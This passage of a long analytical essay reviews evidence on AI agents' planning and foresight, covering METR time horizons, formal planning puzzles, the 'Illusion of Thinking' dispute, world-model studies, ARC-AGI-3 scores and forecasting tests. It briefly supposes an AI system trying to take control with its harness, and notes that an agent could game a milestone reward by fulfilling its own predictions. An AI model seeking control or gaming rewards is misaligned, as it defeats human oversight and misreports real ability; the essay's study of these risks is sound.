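The main reason to doubt that a long time horizon shows foresight is that an agent can often complete a long task as a series of short steps, with quick feedback on each. One of METR's eight-hour tasks is to write code for graphics processors that makes a program for testing financial trades run 30 times faster. The agent can rewrite one function, run the program, and check that it still works and how much faster it is. If the change was a mistake, the agent can find out quickly and try something else.

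Foresight is needed when a choice takes a long time to prove right or wrong, and a long task may not involve such a delay. METR's agents also had no time limit and a large token budget, so they could try a poor plan, discard it and start again, which a restaurant owner can't do after signing a lease.

METR's explanation of the growth in horizons partly supports this objection. In a shorter post about the research, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), METR observed that agents often seem to struggle more with stringing actions together than with the individual steps. A longer horizon therefore probably reflects some improvement in handling sequences. But Kwa and colleagues attribute the growth mainly to greater reliability and better adaptation to mistakes, along with better reasoning and use of tools. An agent adapts to a mistake only after making it, though lookahead might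 have prevented it.

A horizon of a week is still better evidence of planning than a horizon of an hour, because trial and error should become less effective as tasks get longer. In a week-long software project, for example, a data format chosen badly on Monday may not cause trouble until Thursday, and the amount of work lost by starting again grows every day.

Kwa and colleagues were open about how their tasks differed from real work. Nathan Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, quotes their list of five differences, and each one leaves out something that the restaurant owner has to deal with:

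- A program scores every task, which reduces the need for value judgements. Nobody can score her choice of aim that way.
- The agent doesn't interact with other autonomous agents. She has a competitor who will respond to what she does.
- Few tasks require careful use of a limited resource, such as her savings.
- Few tasks punish a single mistake. One bad lease could close both her restaurants.
- The environment usually stays the same unless the agent changes it. Her street will change whatever she does.

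Five tasks are a small exception to the second point because they ask for code that can withstand an adversary. The agent has to anticipate what an opponent might try, although no opponent responds during the task.

To see whether such differences matter, Kwa and colleagues scored the HCAST and RE-Bench tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as limited resources or a changing environment. Models did worse on messier tasks than on tidier ones of the same length. But they improved at similar rates on the messier and tidier halves of the set, and the researchers found no sign of a plateau on the messier half.

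This would be encouraging if the messier tasks tested foresight, but even those were scored automatically and involved no other agents, so the comparison leaves out the two differences that matter most here. The researchers claim only that they found little evidence of slower progress on "somewhat more realistic tasks", and they say progress on the full range of a software engineer's work could still be meaningfully slower.

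Witkin draws a harsher conclusion from the same data. No model succeeded on more than 30% of the messier half of the tasks, and he argues that METR should have made this its main result. However, the figure is now old, covering models only up to early 2025, when the leading ones had a 50% horizon of around 50 minutes. It also depends on how long the messier tasks were, so it doesn't isolate the effect of messiness.

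TH2 removes part of the first difference. Some of its tasks are more open-ended, and METR's researchers scored some of the answers themselves (models remain weaker on such judgement tasks than on coding). Its longer tasks may also make early mistakes more damaging. But a task can be long and open-ended without involving a competitor, a tight budget or a decision that the agent can't reverse.

### How much the hours mean

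Witkin also criticizes the human completion times in which the scale is measured. He calculates that METR had about three successful human attempts for each HCAST task in the study. METR recruited these people mainly through its employees' professional contacts and paid them by the hour, so they earned more by working slowly.

The incentive to be slow was probably weaker than he suggests. METR paid one bonus for success and another for finishing faster than everyone else, equal to the hourly rate multiplied by the average time for the task. The small sample and the choice of people are more serious problems. When METR tested fixes to its own software, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained it. Part of what makes a task long is therefore unfamiliarity, which has little to do with how much planning the task needs.

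These errors affect the horizon more than the doubling time. If every human time were three times too long, every horizon would be too, but the doubling time would stay the same. Kwa and colleagues use this to argue that even if their measurements are off by a factor of ten, the trend leads to agents that can do days or weeks of software work in under a decade.

The argument works only if the error is about the same at every length. If METR timed short tasks accurately but increasingly overestimated the length of longer ones, so that every four real doublings looked like five, the trend would appear faster than it was. This is a particular worry for TH2, because people find it hard to estimate how long a project will take.

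METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 rose from 289 minutes to 320 when METR enlarged its task suite. Lewis's comparison used 293. In a March note on modelling assumptions, METR (2026) wrote that the choice of tasks often makes its estimates uncertain by a factor of two in either direction. It also listed the choice of curve among the most important sources of uncertainty.

Some models may also have seen solutions to the tasks. Witkin identified 35 of the 46 HCAST task families in the study. Eleven of them had public solutions, and in another ten only the tasks were public. An agent that remembers a solution doesn't need to plan one. Newer models may have seen more of these solutions, which would exaggerate the trend. METR keeps most of its tasks private to reduce this risk, but that doesn't help where a solution was already public.

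In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus accepts the graph for the sake of argument but objects to what people infer from it. He considers a 50% success rate an arbitrary and low standard. It is not as low as it sounds for these tasks, because people succeeded in only 286 of 558 attempts (51%) at the HCAST and RE-Bench tasks. The comparison is loose because people could also fail by giving up or running out of time.

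Marcus's point about reliability remains strong for one-off strategic decisions. Between GPT-5 and Opus 4.5, the 50% horizon more than doubled while the 80% horizon rose by two minutes. Extending the logistic curve for Opus 4.5 to 95% success gives a horizon of about two minutes. That estimate is fragile, because even a perfect agent could not get above 95% if one task in twenty were faulty. Still, a 50% horizon of nearly five hours is a poor guide to what a model can do dependably.

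Marcus also points out that the tasks last a day or two at most, whereas a software engineer may oversee projects for months or years. TH2 narrows that difference, although *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) finds far shorter horizons in company data on real work.

He also suspects that much of the recent progress came from the harness, the software that supplies a model with tools, memory and context. A harness does some of the planning itself if it keeps a list of unfinished steps and reruns the tests after each one. Researchers who want to know what a model has learned from reinforcement learning should therefore test it with the same harness before and after that training. Whether the planning comes from the model or the harness matters less for the danger of disempowerment, because an AI system that tried to take control would have its harness too.

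Marcus's last objection is to extrapolating the trend. He compares it to expecting a baby that doubled its weight in four months to keep doubling until college. The November results show that the task horizon was still doubling. But Marcus also warns that the techniques behind this growth may reach their limits on tasks whose answers no program can verify, and a horizon measured on checkable tasks would not detect that.

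## Planning ahead when the rules are known

Puzzles with fully stated rules test planning more directly than a time horizon does, since whoever attempts one already knows what every action does.

Such a planning problem has four parts. The states are the situations that can arise, the actions are the moves available in each state, the transitions determine which state each action leads to, and the goal specifies which states count as success. A plan is a list of actions that reaches the goal. If a van in Leeds has to take a crate to York, the state records where the van and the crate are, and one plan is to load the crate, drive to York and unload it. A program can check any proposed plan by applying its actions one at a time, so these problems are a ready source of verifiable rewards.

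### Greedy choice and lookahead

In some problems, each action also has a reward, and the best plan has the highest total reward. Suppose the restaurant owner has two quiet months to fill. Catering a wedding would earn her £5,000 in the first month and nothing in the second. A trial contract with a nearby office would earn her £2,000 in the first month and £10,000 in the second. A greedy policy takes the action with the highest immediate reward, so it picks the wedding and earns £5,000. A policy that uses lookahead compares the totals for both months, so it picks the contract and earns £12,000.

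Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan*, argue that the step-by-step reasoning of language models is a greedy policy. In their definition, the model in state s chooses

a* = the action a with the highest score r(s, a)

where r(s, a) measures how good the action looks at that moment. They prove that such a policy can lose any amount, since the owner's greedy choice would be the same if the contract paid 10 million in the second month. Beam search, which keeps several promising partial plans instead of one, has the same weakness. If it keeps eight, nine attractive but worthless openings are enough to push out the good one.

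Looking one step further solves the owner's problem, but a planner with any fixed limit on lookahead still can't see what lies just beyond that limit. Wang and colleagues show that in a task of H steps, a planner that looks k steps ahead can miss (H − 1)/(k + 1), rounded down, of the largest possible payoffs. With 25 steps and a lookahead of three, it can miss six.

The proofs about greedy choice assume that the score can leave out future payoffs. If the owner scored the contract at 12 because she expected the second payment, picking the highest score would be the right policy. Experiments are needed to determine whether a model's scores leave out future payoffs.

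### Tests with complete information

Wang and colleagues tested this with questions that a system answers by following links through a network of facts. To find the country where a film's director was born, for example, it might go from the film to the director, then to the director's birthplace, then to the country. For each question, they gave the system part of the network that always contained a path to the answer, so missing information couldn't explain a failure.

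They then changed only the method of choosing steps. The lookahead method simulated two steps before choosing. Their own method, FLARE, ran 16 simulations up to three steps deep and used the results to revise its estimate of each first step. It then took one step and planned again. The researchers also identified traps, which are first steps that score well but lead away from the answer.

| Method | Chose a trap at the first step | Recovered after its first error | Accuracy on the ComplexWebQuestions set |
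|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy choice | 55.6% | 5.4% | 59.8% |
| Beam search | 71.9% | 11.4% | 63.3% |
| Two-step lookahead | 23.6% | 22.4% | 66.5% |
| FLARE | 17.8% | 29.7% | 71.8% |

As questions required longer paths, accuracy fell quickly with greedy choice and beam search, and more slowly with lookahead. When the researchers forced a correct first step, the methods performed equally well, which suggests that most of the lost accuracy came from the first decision.

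The models were two sizes of Llama 3.1, GPT-4o mini, and GPT-4o. The benefit of lookahead didn't shrink as models got bigger. In one set of comparisons, FLARE raised the smallest model's accuracy by 11.2 percentage points and GPT-4o's by 15.4.

All four models date from 2024, though, and none is a reasoning model. A reasoning model can write out several continuations before it acts, so the definition of reasoning as greedy choice may not fit it. In the paper's own results on household chores in ALFWorld, a text simulation, FLARE raised an agent's success rate from 61.3% to 77.8%, but a model trained by reinforcement learning to think before acting reached 77.4%. The two differ by less than one task in 200. Training may therefore provide much of what an explicit search adds, and I would not extend the paper's conclusion to current reasoning models without testing them.

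### From PlanBench to competition puzzles

*PlanBench* (2022) introduced a standard set of formal planning puzzles for testing language models. Its best-known puzzle is Blocksworld, in which the player rearranges stacks of blocks by moving one block at a time. GPT-4 failed most of the Blocksworld tests. By September 2024, according to *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (2024), the best ordinary language model solved 62.6% of the standard problems.

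*Planning in Strawberry Fields* (2024) reports that o1-preview, an early OpenAI reasoning model, solved 97.8% of a set of block-stacking problems with three to five blocks and plans of 2 to 16 steps. Its success rate dropped quickly on larger problems.

o1-preview's success rate also dropped when the researchers renamed actions and objects such as "pick up" and "block". Renaming doesn't change which moves are possible or where they lead, so it should hurt a system that recalls solutions from text about stacking blocks, but not one that works only from the rules. o1-preview solved 52.8% of the problems when the names were replaced with unrelated words, and 37.3% when they were replaced with random strings. Earlier models had scored zero with random strings. Fast Downward, a conventional planning program, solved every renamed problem in about a quarter of a second each.

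Renaming is an imperfect test. A drop in performance doesn't prove that a model was only recalling, because meaningful names also make a problem easier to keep track of, as they do for people. And a model may recognise a familiar puzzle from its structure even when every name is new.

*Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) used much harder problems. Its 360 newly generated tasks cover eight kinds of puzzle from a 2023 planning competition, including Blocksworld tasks with up to 477 blocks. The models had no tools, and a separate program checked every plan. The classical planners had 30 minutes per task. A 2026 revision added Gemini 3.1 Pro.

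| System | Tasks solved with ordinary names (of 360) | Tasks solved with random names (of 360) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu, the best classical planner tested | 234 | 234 |

The overall gains and the reduction in the penalty for renaming are both large. Some of the models' valid plans ran to more than 200 steps. Gemini 3.1 Pro's written reasoning shows that it often recognised four of the eight puzzles despite the random names, but this doesn't seem to explain its score. Renaming reduced the number of tasks it solved by seven across those four puzzles, and by the same number across the four it never recognised.

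Gemini 3.1 Pro narrowly beat the planner Scorpion Maidu overall, but the results varied widely between puzzles. Gemini solved 44 of 45 tasks in one puzzle where the planner solved 23, but only 16 in another where the planner solved 31. Corrêa and colleagues note that the models did best where the same pattern of actions repeats.

Some of the solutions also needed little lookahead. In Blocksworld, Gemini often put every block on the table and then built the required stacks from the bottom up. This always works, although it can waste many moves. The tests accepted any valid plan, and classical planners remain well ahead at finding the shortest one. Sokoban, in which the player pushes boxes through a warehouse, requires more lookahead because one bad push can make the puzzle unsolvable. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 15 Sokoban tasks, and Scorpion Maidu solved 22.

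### The "Illusion of Thinking" dispute

In June 2025, researchers at Apple argued in *The Illusion of Thinking* that reasoning models fail completely when puzzles become complex enough. One puzzle was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The models' accuracy fell to zero as the researchers added disks. The models also wrote less reasoning once a puzzle was too hard for them, which looked like giving up.

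Critics replied that the longest puzzles tested how much a model could write. A tower of N disks takes 2^N − 1 moves, which is 32,767 for 15 disks. Even at five word fragments per move, the answer would be over 160,000 fragments long. *Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) reports that several models did very well on 15 disks when asked for a short program that prints the moves. The test was preliminary. The result shows that the models knew the method, but they could have recalled it rather than worked it out, since the program is a textbook exercise.

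The comment's more useful point is that the number of moves is a poor measure of how far ahead a solver has to look. The Tower of Hanoi has a long solution, but a simple rule determines each move. A shorter puzzle with many plausible moves at each step can require much more planning.

Another objection concerned River Crossing, a puzzle in which pairs of people cross a river in a small boat under rules about who may be left with whom. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) points out that some versions in the Apple study had no solution. The Apple researchers then restricted their analysis to fewer than six pairs and replied that most models had already failed with three. The three-pair version is solvable and takes only 11 moves, so neither impossible cases nor the length of the answer can explain that failure.

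The researchers also gave the models the correct algorithm for the Tower of Hanoi and for a puzzle about jumping checkers, but performance still collapsed at about the same point. They took this as evidence of a deeper weakness in reasoning. But the models already had the plan, so they failed at something other than finding one.

### Failing to carry out a plan

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, separate planning, which is deciding what steps to take, from execution, which is carrying them out. On the earlier assumption of a constant error rate and no recovery, a model with per-step accuracy p can complete this many steps at success rate s:

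H = ln s / ln p

A model that is 99% accurate per step has a 50% chance of completing a task of about 69 steps. At 99.9% accuracy, that length rises to about 693 steps. Time horizons could therefore grow a great deal because models make fewer errors, without any improvement in planning.

One experiment measured execution by itself by giving models a list of common words, each with a number attached, and telling them which words to look up. The models only had to keep a running total. Most got the first step right almost every time, but when they had to answer without writing out any reasoning, even the best of the smaller models fell below 50% accuracy within 15 turns.

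Errors also became more frequent as the task went on. When the researchers inserted wrong totals into the record of earlier turns, models made more new mistakes, apparently because they continued the pattern of errors. Larger models were no less prone to this. These results complicate the earlier idea that a rising risk of failure indicates a lack of foresight, because here the risk rose in a task that required no foresight.

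Reasoning models didn't have this problem. A separate test measured the longest list of words that a model could add up in one go at least 80% of the time. Large models that answered directly managed no more than six words, while Gemini 2.5 Pro managed 120, Claude Sonnet 4 managed 432 and GPT-5 managed 2,176. The task is artificial, and a model can add the numbers in any order, so it is easier than a plan in which each step depends on the last. Still, Sinha and colleagues give good reasons to think the Tower of Hanoi failures were failures of execution, though their explanation doesn't easily explain failures on a River Crossing puzzle of 11 moves.

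*SokoBench* (Monti, Nicolini and colleagues, January 2026) reduced Sokoban to a straight corridor with one box, where the only solution is to keep pushing in the same direction. Three reasoning models became much less accurate when the solution took more than about 25 moves. The corridor offers no choices to plan, though the abstract describes the drop as a possible limit on forward planning. The paper's own analysis attributes the errors to miscounting, since a model that loses track of the corridor's length will push too many or too few times. The models in Corrêa and colleagues' study produced valid plans many times longer.

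### Whether models use the lookahead they write

A model can also succeed at a planning puzzle without looking far ahead, as Gemini's method for Blocksworld shows. The best evidence on this comes from *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026), in which 27 models played four-in-a-row against one another on a 4-by-9 board. The researchers then used GPT-5 to turn 9,696 pieces of written reasoning from 14 of the models into trees of the moves considered.

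On average, the models looked between 1 and 3.5 moves ahead, counting both players' moves. Earlier research found that human players look 4 to 6 moves ahead, and experts look further. Models that considered more candidate moves won more often, but once the researchers controlled for the number of candidates, looking further ahead made no measurable difference to how often a model won.

The models often wrote about distant moves without using them to choose. Chen and colleagues compared two ways of predicting each choice from the tree. The deep version carried the value of the deepest positions back to the first move, while the shallow version scored only the position right after that move. The shallow version predicted every model's choices better. When the two disagreed and one was right, the shallow version was right 1,236 times and the deep version 512 times.

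They then deleted parts of the reasoning and had three models choose again. Removing everything about the chosen move changed the choice in 32% to 60% of cases. When they put back only the passages about its immediate effects, the choice changed in less than 5% of cases, and restoring the deeper passages made little further difference.

This is strong evidence of short-sighted choice, but it has two limitations. A passage about a move's immediate effects may include a conclusion the model reached by looking further ahead, in which case deleting the deeper passages wouldn't remove all their influence. The 14 models also didn't include closed models such as GPT-5, because the developers of closed models release only summaries of the reasoning. The models that do best on formal puzzles may use lookahead better.

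A model could also plan internally before it writes anything. *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* (2026) tested this by trying to predict upcoming text from a model's internal activity. For the next two word fragments, the correct one was among the top five predictions more than half the time. Predictions further ahead were less accurate, except on tasks with a regular pattern. A model that plans little internally can still plan in writing, so this finding makes it more important to know whether the written lookahead affects the model's choice.

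### What known rules leave out

Reasoning models can now find valid plans for many unfamiliar formal problems about as often as the best conventional planners, whereas GPT-3.5 found none. Corrêa and colleagues suggest that training for reasoning explains most of the jump between GPT-4.1 and GPT-5, which is plausible for work that a program can check. It is less clear whether lookahead has improved as much as the scores. Better execution and general recipes account for some of the gain, and the four-in-a-row results show that a model can play better by considering more moves without looking further ahead.

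The puzzles also leave out much of what makes the restaurant owner's decision hard. Nobody gives her a list of states and actions or tells her what each action will lead to, and she has to choose the goal herself. In some newer tests, the system does have to discover the rules for itself. Monti and colleagues found a small version of her problem when they asked GPT-5-mini only to describe the corridor in formal terms and had a conventional planner find the solution. The descriptions had syntax errors in just 7 of 320 runs, and in the rest the planner nearly always returned a valid solution to the problem as described. But accuracy improved only modestly, because many of those solutions were for a corridor of the wrong length.

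## Predicting consequences: world models and forecasts of real events

Outside puzzles, an agent usually has to produce its own description of the situation, as GPT-5-mini did for the corridor. That description has to include how each action the agent might take would change the world.

### What a world model does

A world model takes in a state and a candidate action and returns a predicted next state:

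ŝ = W(s, a)

For the restaurant owner, s might include her savings, her weekly number of diners and her competitor's prices. If a is a 10% price rise, ŝ is her estimate of all these a month later. To look two months ahead, she puts ŝ back into the model with her next action. In a formal puzzle, the stated rules serve as W and always give the correct next state.

A world model bases each prediction on the previous one, so errors carry over. Suppose a restaurant owner overestimates next month's diners by 2%, and the error grows by a fifth every month because she hires and orders based on it. The error is about 18% after a year and 159% after two. Other errors shrink, as when she orders too many napkins in March and so orders fewer in April. How far ahead a world model is useful therefore depends both on how accurate each step is and on whether the situation magnifies or corrects errors.

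The direct way to test whether a language model has a world model is to describe a situation and an action, ask what happens next, and compare the answer with what actually happens. Good tests change one detail at a time. A model that predicts that a glass will slide off a tilted table should change its prediction if the glass is glued down, but a model that has only memorized how such stories usually end may still predict that it will slide. The question about walking to the car repair shop was an informal test of this kind.

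Researchers can also train a small program, called a probe, to read a fact about the situation, such as the position of a game piece, from the model's internal activity. If the probe succeeds, the activity contains that information, but the model may not use it. To test whether it does, researchers can change that activity to represent a different position and see whether the model's predictions change to match.

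Having a world model and using it well are separate abilities, and giving agents a simulator from outside tests the second without the first.

### Agents with a perfect simulator

In *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight*, Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2026) let nine models that can read images choose, at every step, whether to take an action for real or try it in a simulator. The four agent tasks were FrozenLake, finding a location in a house-like 3D scene, moving objects with a robot arm, and Sokoban. For these tasks, the simulator was an exact copy of the task environment, so its predictions were always right. The models also answered questions about pictures, with a video generator as the simulator.

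In the comparison below, a model "used" the simulator if it called it at least once in an attempt.

| Model | Used it in agent tasks | Success without it | Success with it | Used it for picture questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 27% | 27% | 22% | 9.7% |
| GPT-4o | 18% | 40% | 36% | 0.2% |
| GPT-5 mini | 61% | 41% | 43% | 0.9% |
| GPT-5 | 21% | 47% | 48% | 0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 99.6% | 35% | 27% | 37% |
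| Llama 4 Scout | 66% | 42% | 38% | 36% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 7% | 20% | 20% | 0.5% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 32B | 53% | 40% | 34% | 0.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 72B | 22% | 37% | 33% | 1.2% |

Six of the nine models did worse at the agent tasks when they had the simulator. The model that called the simulator almost every time had the largest fall, eight percentage points, which is more than the 5% given in the paper's abstract. Accuracy on the picture questions barely changed. When agents had to simulate before acting, average success fell on every agent task.

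Qian and colleagues had GPT-4o label the reasons for success and failure. Simulations sometimes helped an agent understand its situation or improve its plan. More often, agents got stuck in loops, kept revising their plans without acting, or misread what the simulator showed them. On picture questions, they tended to ask for vague simulations, and the vague results confused them. They also used the simulator mostly to check one guess, and a wrong guess could produce a plausible simulation that seemed to confirm it. The researchers suggest that agents should propose several possibilities and simulate each one.

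Some of the harm may come from the set-up. In the algorithm as published, a simulated action uses up one of the agent's limited steps, as a real one does, so an agent that simulates a lot has fewer real moves left. Each simulation also starts from the real present, so the agent can see the result of its next action but can't follow a long sequence. The lower success rate of attempts with more calls is also weak evidence of misuse, because an agent is likely to make more calls when a problem is hard.

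These objections don't explain why GPT-5 never called the simulator for the picture questions. But they do mean the study is better evidence of how agents behave with an unfamiliar tool than of how much they could gain from accurate predictions. The two GPT-5 models were also the strongest tested and the only ones whose average improved. GPT-5 went from 77% to 89% in FrozenLake and from 6% to 14% in Sokoban, although the Sokoban gain seems to be five more puzzles out of 64.

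### Training a model to predict before it acts

Researchers can also train an agent to make its own predictions instead of using an external simulator. *Internalizing the Future* (Zhang, Zhou et al., 2026) trained a small model to write down, before each action, what it expected to happen next and how likely its plan was to succeed. The model predicted a short outline of the coming steps instead of every detail, because detailed predictions accumulate errors faster.

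The researchers tried the obvious method, which is to show the model examples of such predictions and then apply reinforcement learning. The model produced text that looked like foresight, but its predictions were often wrong or had little to do with what followed. They call this the "format-capability gap". It would help explain the four-in-a-row results, in which models wrote about distant moves, but this had little effect on their choices.

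Their remedy has three stages:

1. In mid-training, which comes between general training on text and the final training for particular tasks, the model reads a huge number of records of agents at work. At random points the researchers insert a summary of what happened later in the same record, with another model's estimate of the chance of success. The model has to learn to produce this summary from the earlier part alone.
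2. The model then studies a smaller set of examples that teach it to write its prediction in a fixed format before each action.
3. Reinforcement learning rewards it for completing the task, for naming milestones that later turn up, and for giving accurate probabilities.

The reward for accurate probabilities is

R = I − (q − I)²

where q is the model's stated chance of success, and I is 1 if its final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. A model that says 80% gets 0.96 if it succeeds and −0.64 if it fails. One that says 30% gets 0.51 or −0.09. Over many attempts, the best policy is to state the true probability, so a model gains nothing by exaggerating its confidence. That matters because the training also uses q to judge individual steps, which gives the model feedback before the task is over. It is therefore a partial answer to the credit-assignment problem.

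Zhang and colleagues tested the method on questions that require searching Wikipedia and on AIME mathematics problems. Reinforcement learning was the last stage of training for all the versions below.

| Mid-training | Writes predictions before acting | Reinforcement learning | Search score | Mathematics score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary records | No | Ordinary | 46.1 | 28.0 |
| Ordinary records | Yes | Ordinary | 47.0 | 28.0 |
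| Records with future summaries | No | Ordinary | 45.2 | 27.8 |
| Records with future summaries | Yes | Ordinary | 49.1 | 28.4 |
| Records with future summaries | Yes | Also rewards good predictions | 50.6 | 29.5 |

After reinforcement learning, writing predictions raised the search score by 0.9 points for the model with ordinary mid-training and by 3.9 points for the one that had seen future summaries. Before reinforcement learning, writing predictions had lowered the first model's score from 38.2 to 37.4 and raised the second's from 39.9 to 41.8. This fits the claim that a model needs some ability to predict before writing predictions helps it much. The gains are modest, though. An earlier method of training on predicted outcomes reached 48.4 and 28.6 with ordinary mid-training, and all these results come from one 2-billion-parameter model, which is tiny by current standards.

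A subtler difficulty with the milestone reward is that the agent earns it when the milestones it named appear in its own later work, over which it has a good deal of control. If it predicts that it will look up a film's director, it can make the prediction true by doing so. The reward is useful for sticking to a plan, but a model could earn it while learning little about how the world responds. The probability reward is harder to earn this way because the right answer doesn't depend on what the agent intended.

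### Finding the rules and the goal

Both studies gave the agent its goal. ARC-AGI-3, a set of 135 small turn-based games that the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026, does not give the player the goal or the rules. The player has to experiment to find out what each action does, work out what counts as winning, and then plan a way to win. The Decoder reported at the launch that people without instructions or prior knowledge solved every game.

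The score for each level is based on the squared ratio of human actions to the agent's actions, and thinking doesn't count as an action. An agent that takes twice as many actions as the human baseline gets about a quarter of the credit for a level, and one that takes ten times as many gets about 1%. An agent with a very low score may therefore have completed some levels, but with many more actions than people took. Similarly, a score of 60% doesn't mean that the agent solved 60% of the games.

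The best score by a leading model at ARC-AGI-3's launch was 0.37%, revised to 0.50% in April. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5 had reached 30.16% by 24 July. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, also from ARC Prize, reports that OpenAI's next flagship scored 62.7% in September with the standard harness and 99.9% with one that uses OpenAI's own methods for managing context. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports newer scores from results the foundation released on 4 December.

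| When reported | Model | Standard harness | Harness with the developer's context management |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | Best model at launch (revised figure) | 0.50% | not reported |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 30.16% | not reported |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| December 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| December 2026 | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| December 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | not reported |

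For comparison, OpenAI estimates that the average human tester would score 48% on the public games. The scores in the table come from different games, so the comparison is approximate.

ARC Prize found that GPT-6 Astra invented a shorthand for its notes on each game, recording where objects were, how they affected one another and which actions it planned to take in what order. In a separate test with coding tools, it played a maze game with guards and moving patrols. It wrote separate programs to find routes, model combat and predict where the patrols would go, then wrote another to check its predictions against what happened. This is close to what Qian and colleagues found missing in agents given a perfect simulator.

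With the developer's context management, Astra needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. Once a leading model has worked out how a game behaves, it generally plays about as efficiently as a person. ARC Prize had expected AI systems to keep needing more experiments than people, even when they eventually won.

Training on similar games may account for part of the rise. Anthropic hasn't explained the improvement in Claude Opus 5, but The Decoder considers specially labelled data and reinforcement learning plausible causes. Small games suit reinforcement learning because they are easy to check and restart. Keeping the test games from the public stops a model from memorising them, but it doesn't stop a developer from training on thousands of similar ones. If the models improved this way, the gain is real but may not carry over to situations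 unlike games.

ARC Prize points out that the games are deterministic, so the same action in the same situation always has the same result, and that their goals are fixed. Discovering a goal is also different from choosing one. Each game's designer set its goal, so the player can look for clues to it, but someone deciding whether a second branch is worth having has no preset answer to find.

### What the difference between harnesses shows

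Most of the difference comes from memory. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that when an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, played in the standard harness, the harness threw away its private reasoning after each action. The model could see its past moves and its short notes about them, but not the reasoning behind them, so it had to work out the game again every turn. Once the record grew past 175,000 characters, its oldest moves disappeared as well.

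They changed two settings so that the harness kept the model's private reasoning and summarized old material instead of deleting it. The model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote a sixth as much. OpenAI has an obvious interest in harnesses that suit its models, but ARC Prize's tests of Astra also suggest that the harness strongly affects scores. With the reasoning setting at "none", Astra still scored 96.7% with OpenAI's context management. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* notes that this is 34 points higher than Astra's best result in the standard harness, and concludes that the software made more difference than the amount of reasoning.

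TNW's headline overstates the evidence. Neither harness contains any information about how a game works, so the model must discover the rules itself. The harness determines whether the world model it builds is kept for the next turn. GPT-5.6 Sol also reached only 38.3% with its memory intact, while GPT-6 Astra scored over 96% at every reasoning setting. This suggests that the model improved a great deal, though the scores come from different sets of games.

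A test by Agno, which sells agent software, suggests that most of the difficulty in the games lies in working out the rules, and that a fairly modest model can follow them once they are written down. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 96.15 on the public games in Agno's own harness, without notes from an earlier attempt. Agno then gave other models the manuals it had written, and Gemini 3.7 Flash, a weaker model, scored 96.42 in one run and 88.78 in another. But the comparison doesn't include runs of the weaker models without a manual, so it doesn't show how much the manuals helped. Agno was also testing its own product.

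ARC Prize defends the standard harness by arguing that a truly general AI should manage without special help, and that all models should face the same conditions. The lower scores also deserve to be taken seriously because, in the standard harness, a model has to leave notes that it can work from later, when it remembers little else. A project lasting years will exceed any model's working memory, so an agent will depend on such notes or summaries whichever harness it has. If it records the wrong things in March, it will be planning from a faulty account of the project in September. On this reading, the standard scores are better evidence of how models would handle long projects than the perfect scores are, and they have also risen quickly.

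### Forecasts of real events

Games can show whether an AI learns how a new situation works, but real events have far more causes and nobody can replay them. Forecasting tournaments collect predictions about real events before the outcomes are known, so a model cannot answer from memory, which is the main problem with testing it on past events.

*The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde, 2026) tested how well models could rank 30 American technology projects by how much money they would raise on Kickstarter, a crowdfunding website. All 30 projects launched after the models' training data ended, and they were still raising money during the test. The researchers showed each model every pair of projects and asked which would raise more. They presented each pair twice, once in each order, to cancel out any tendency to favour whichever came first. They used each model's 870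 answers to rank the projects, and when fundraising closed, they compared each ranking with the amounts raised.

They recruited 346 managers online to make the same kind of comparison from the same information. Three investors with MBAs also ranked all the projects under supervision and without using any technology.

A rank correlation measures how closely two rankings agree, from 1 for the same order to −1 for the reverse order, with 0 meaning no relation. The human results ranged from 0.04 to 0.45. Several models scored above 0.60, and the best, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.74. It ordered about 79% of pairs correctly, compared with roughly 60% for the best human forecaster. Neither averaging several models' forecasts nor combining human and model forecasts beat the best model alone.

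These are impressive results for models that are now more than a generation old, but 30 projects is a small sample. By the usual approximation, a correlation of 0.74 from 30 cases is compatible with a true value from about 0.5 to 0.9. The best of many models was probably also somewhat lucky, so the scores of the other leading models are a safer guide than 0.74. None of the people were "superforecasters", the small group with outstanding records in earlier tournaments. A manager answering an online survey also has less reason to think hard than one deciding how to spend her own money.

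The tournament tested only how well the projects were ranked. Most forecasting tournaments ask for probabilities and mark them with the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where lower is better. A forecaster who says 80% gets 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't. Zhang and colleagues built this score into their reward. It penalises unjustified confidence, which a ranking doesn't measure. Someone deciding whether to invest needs to know how likely a project is to fail, as well as which of two projects is better.

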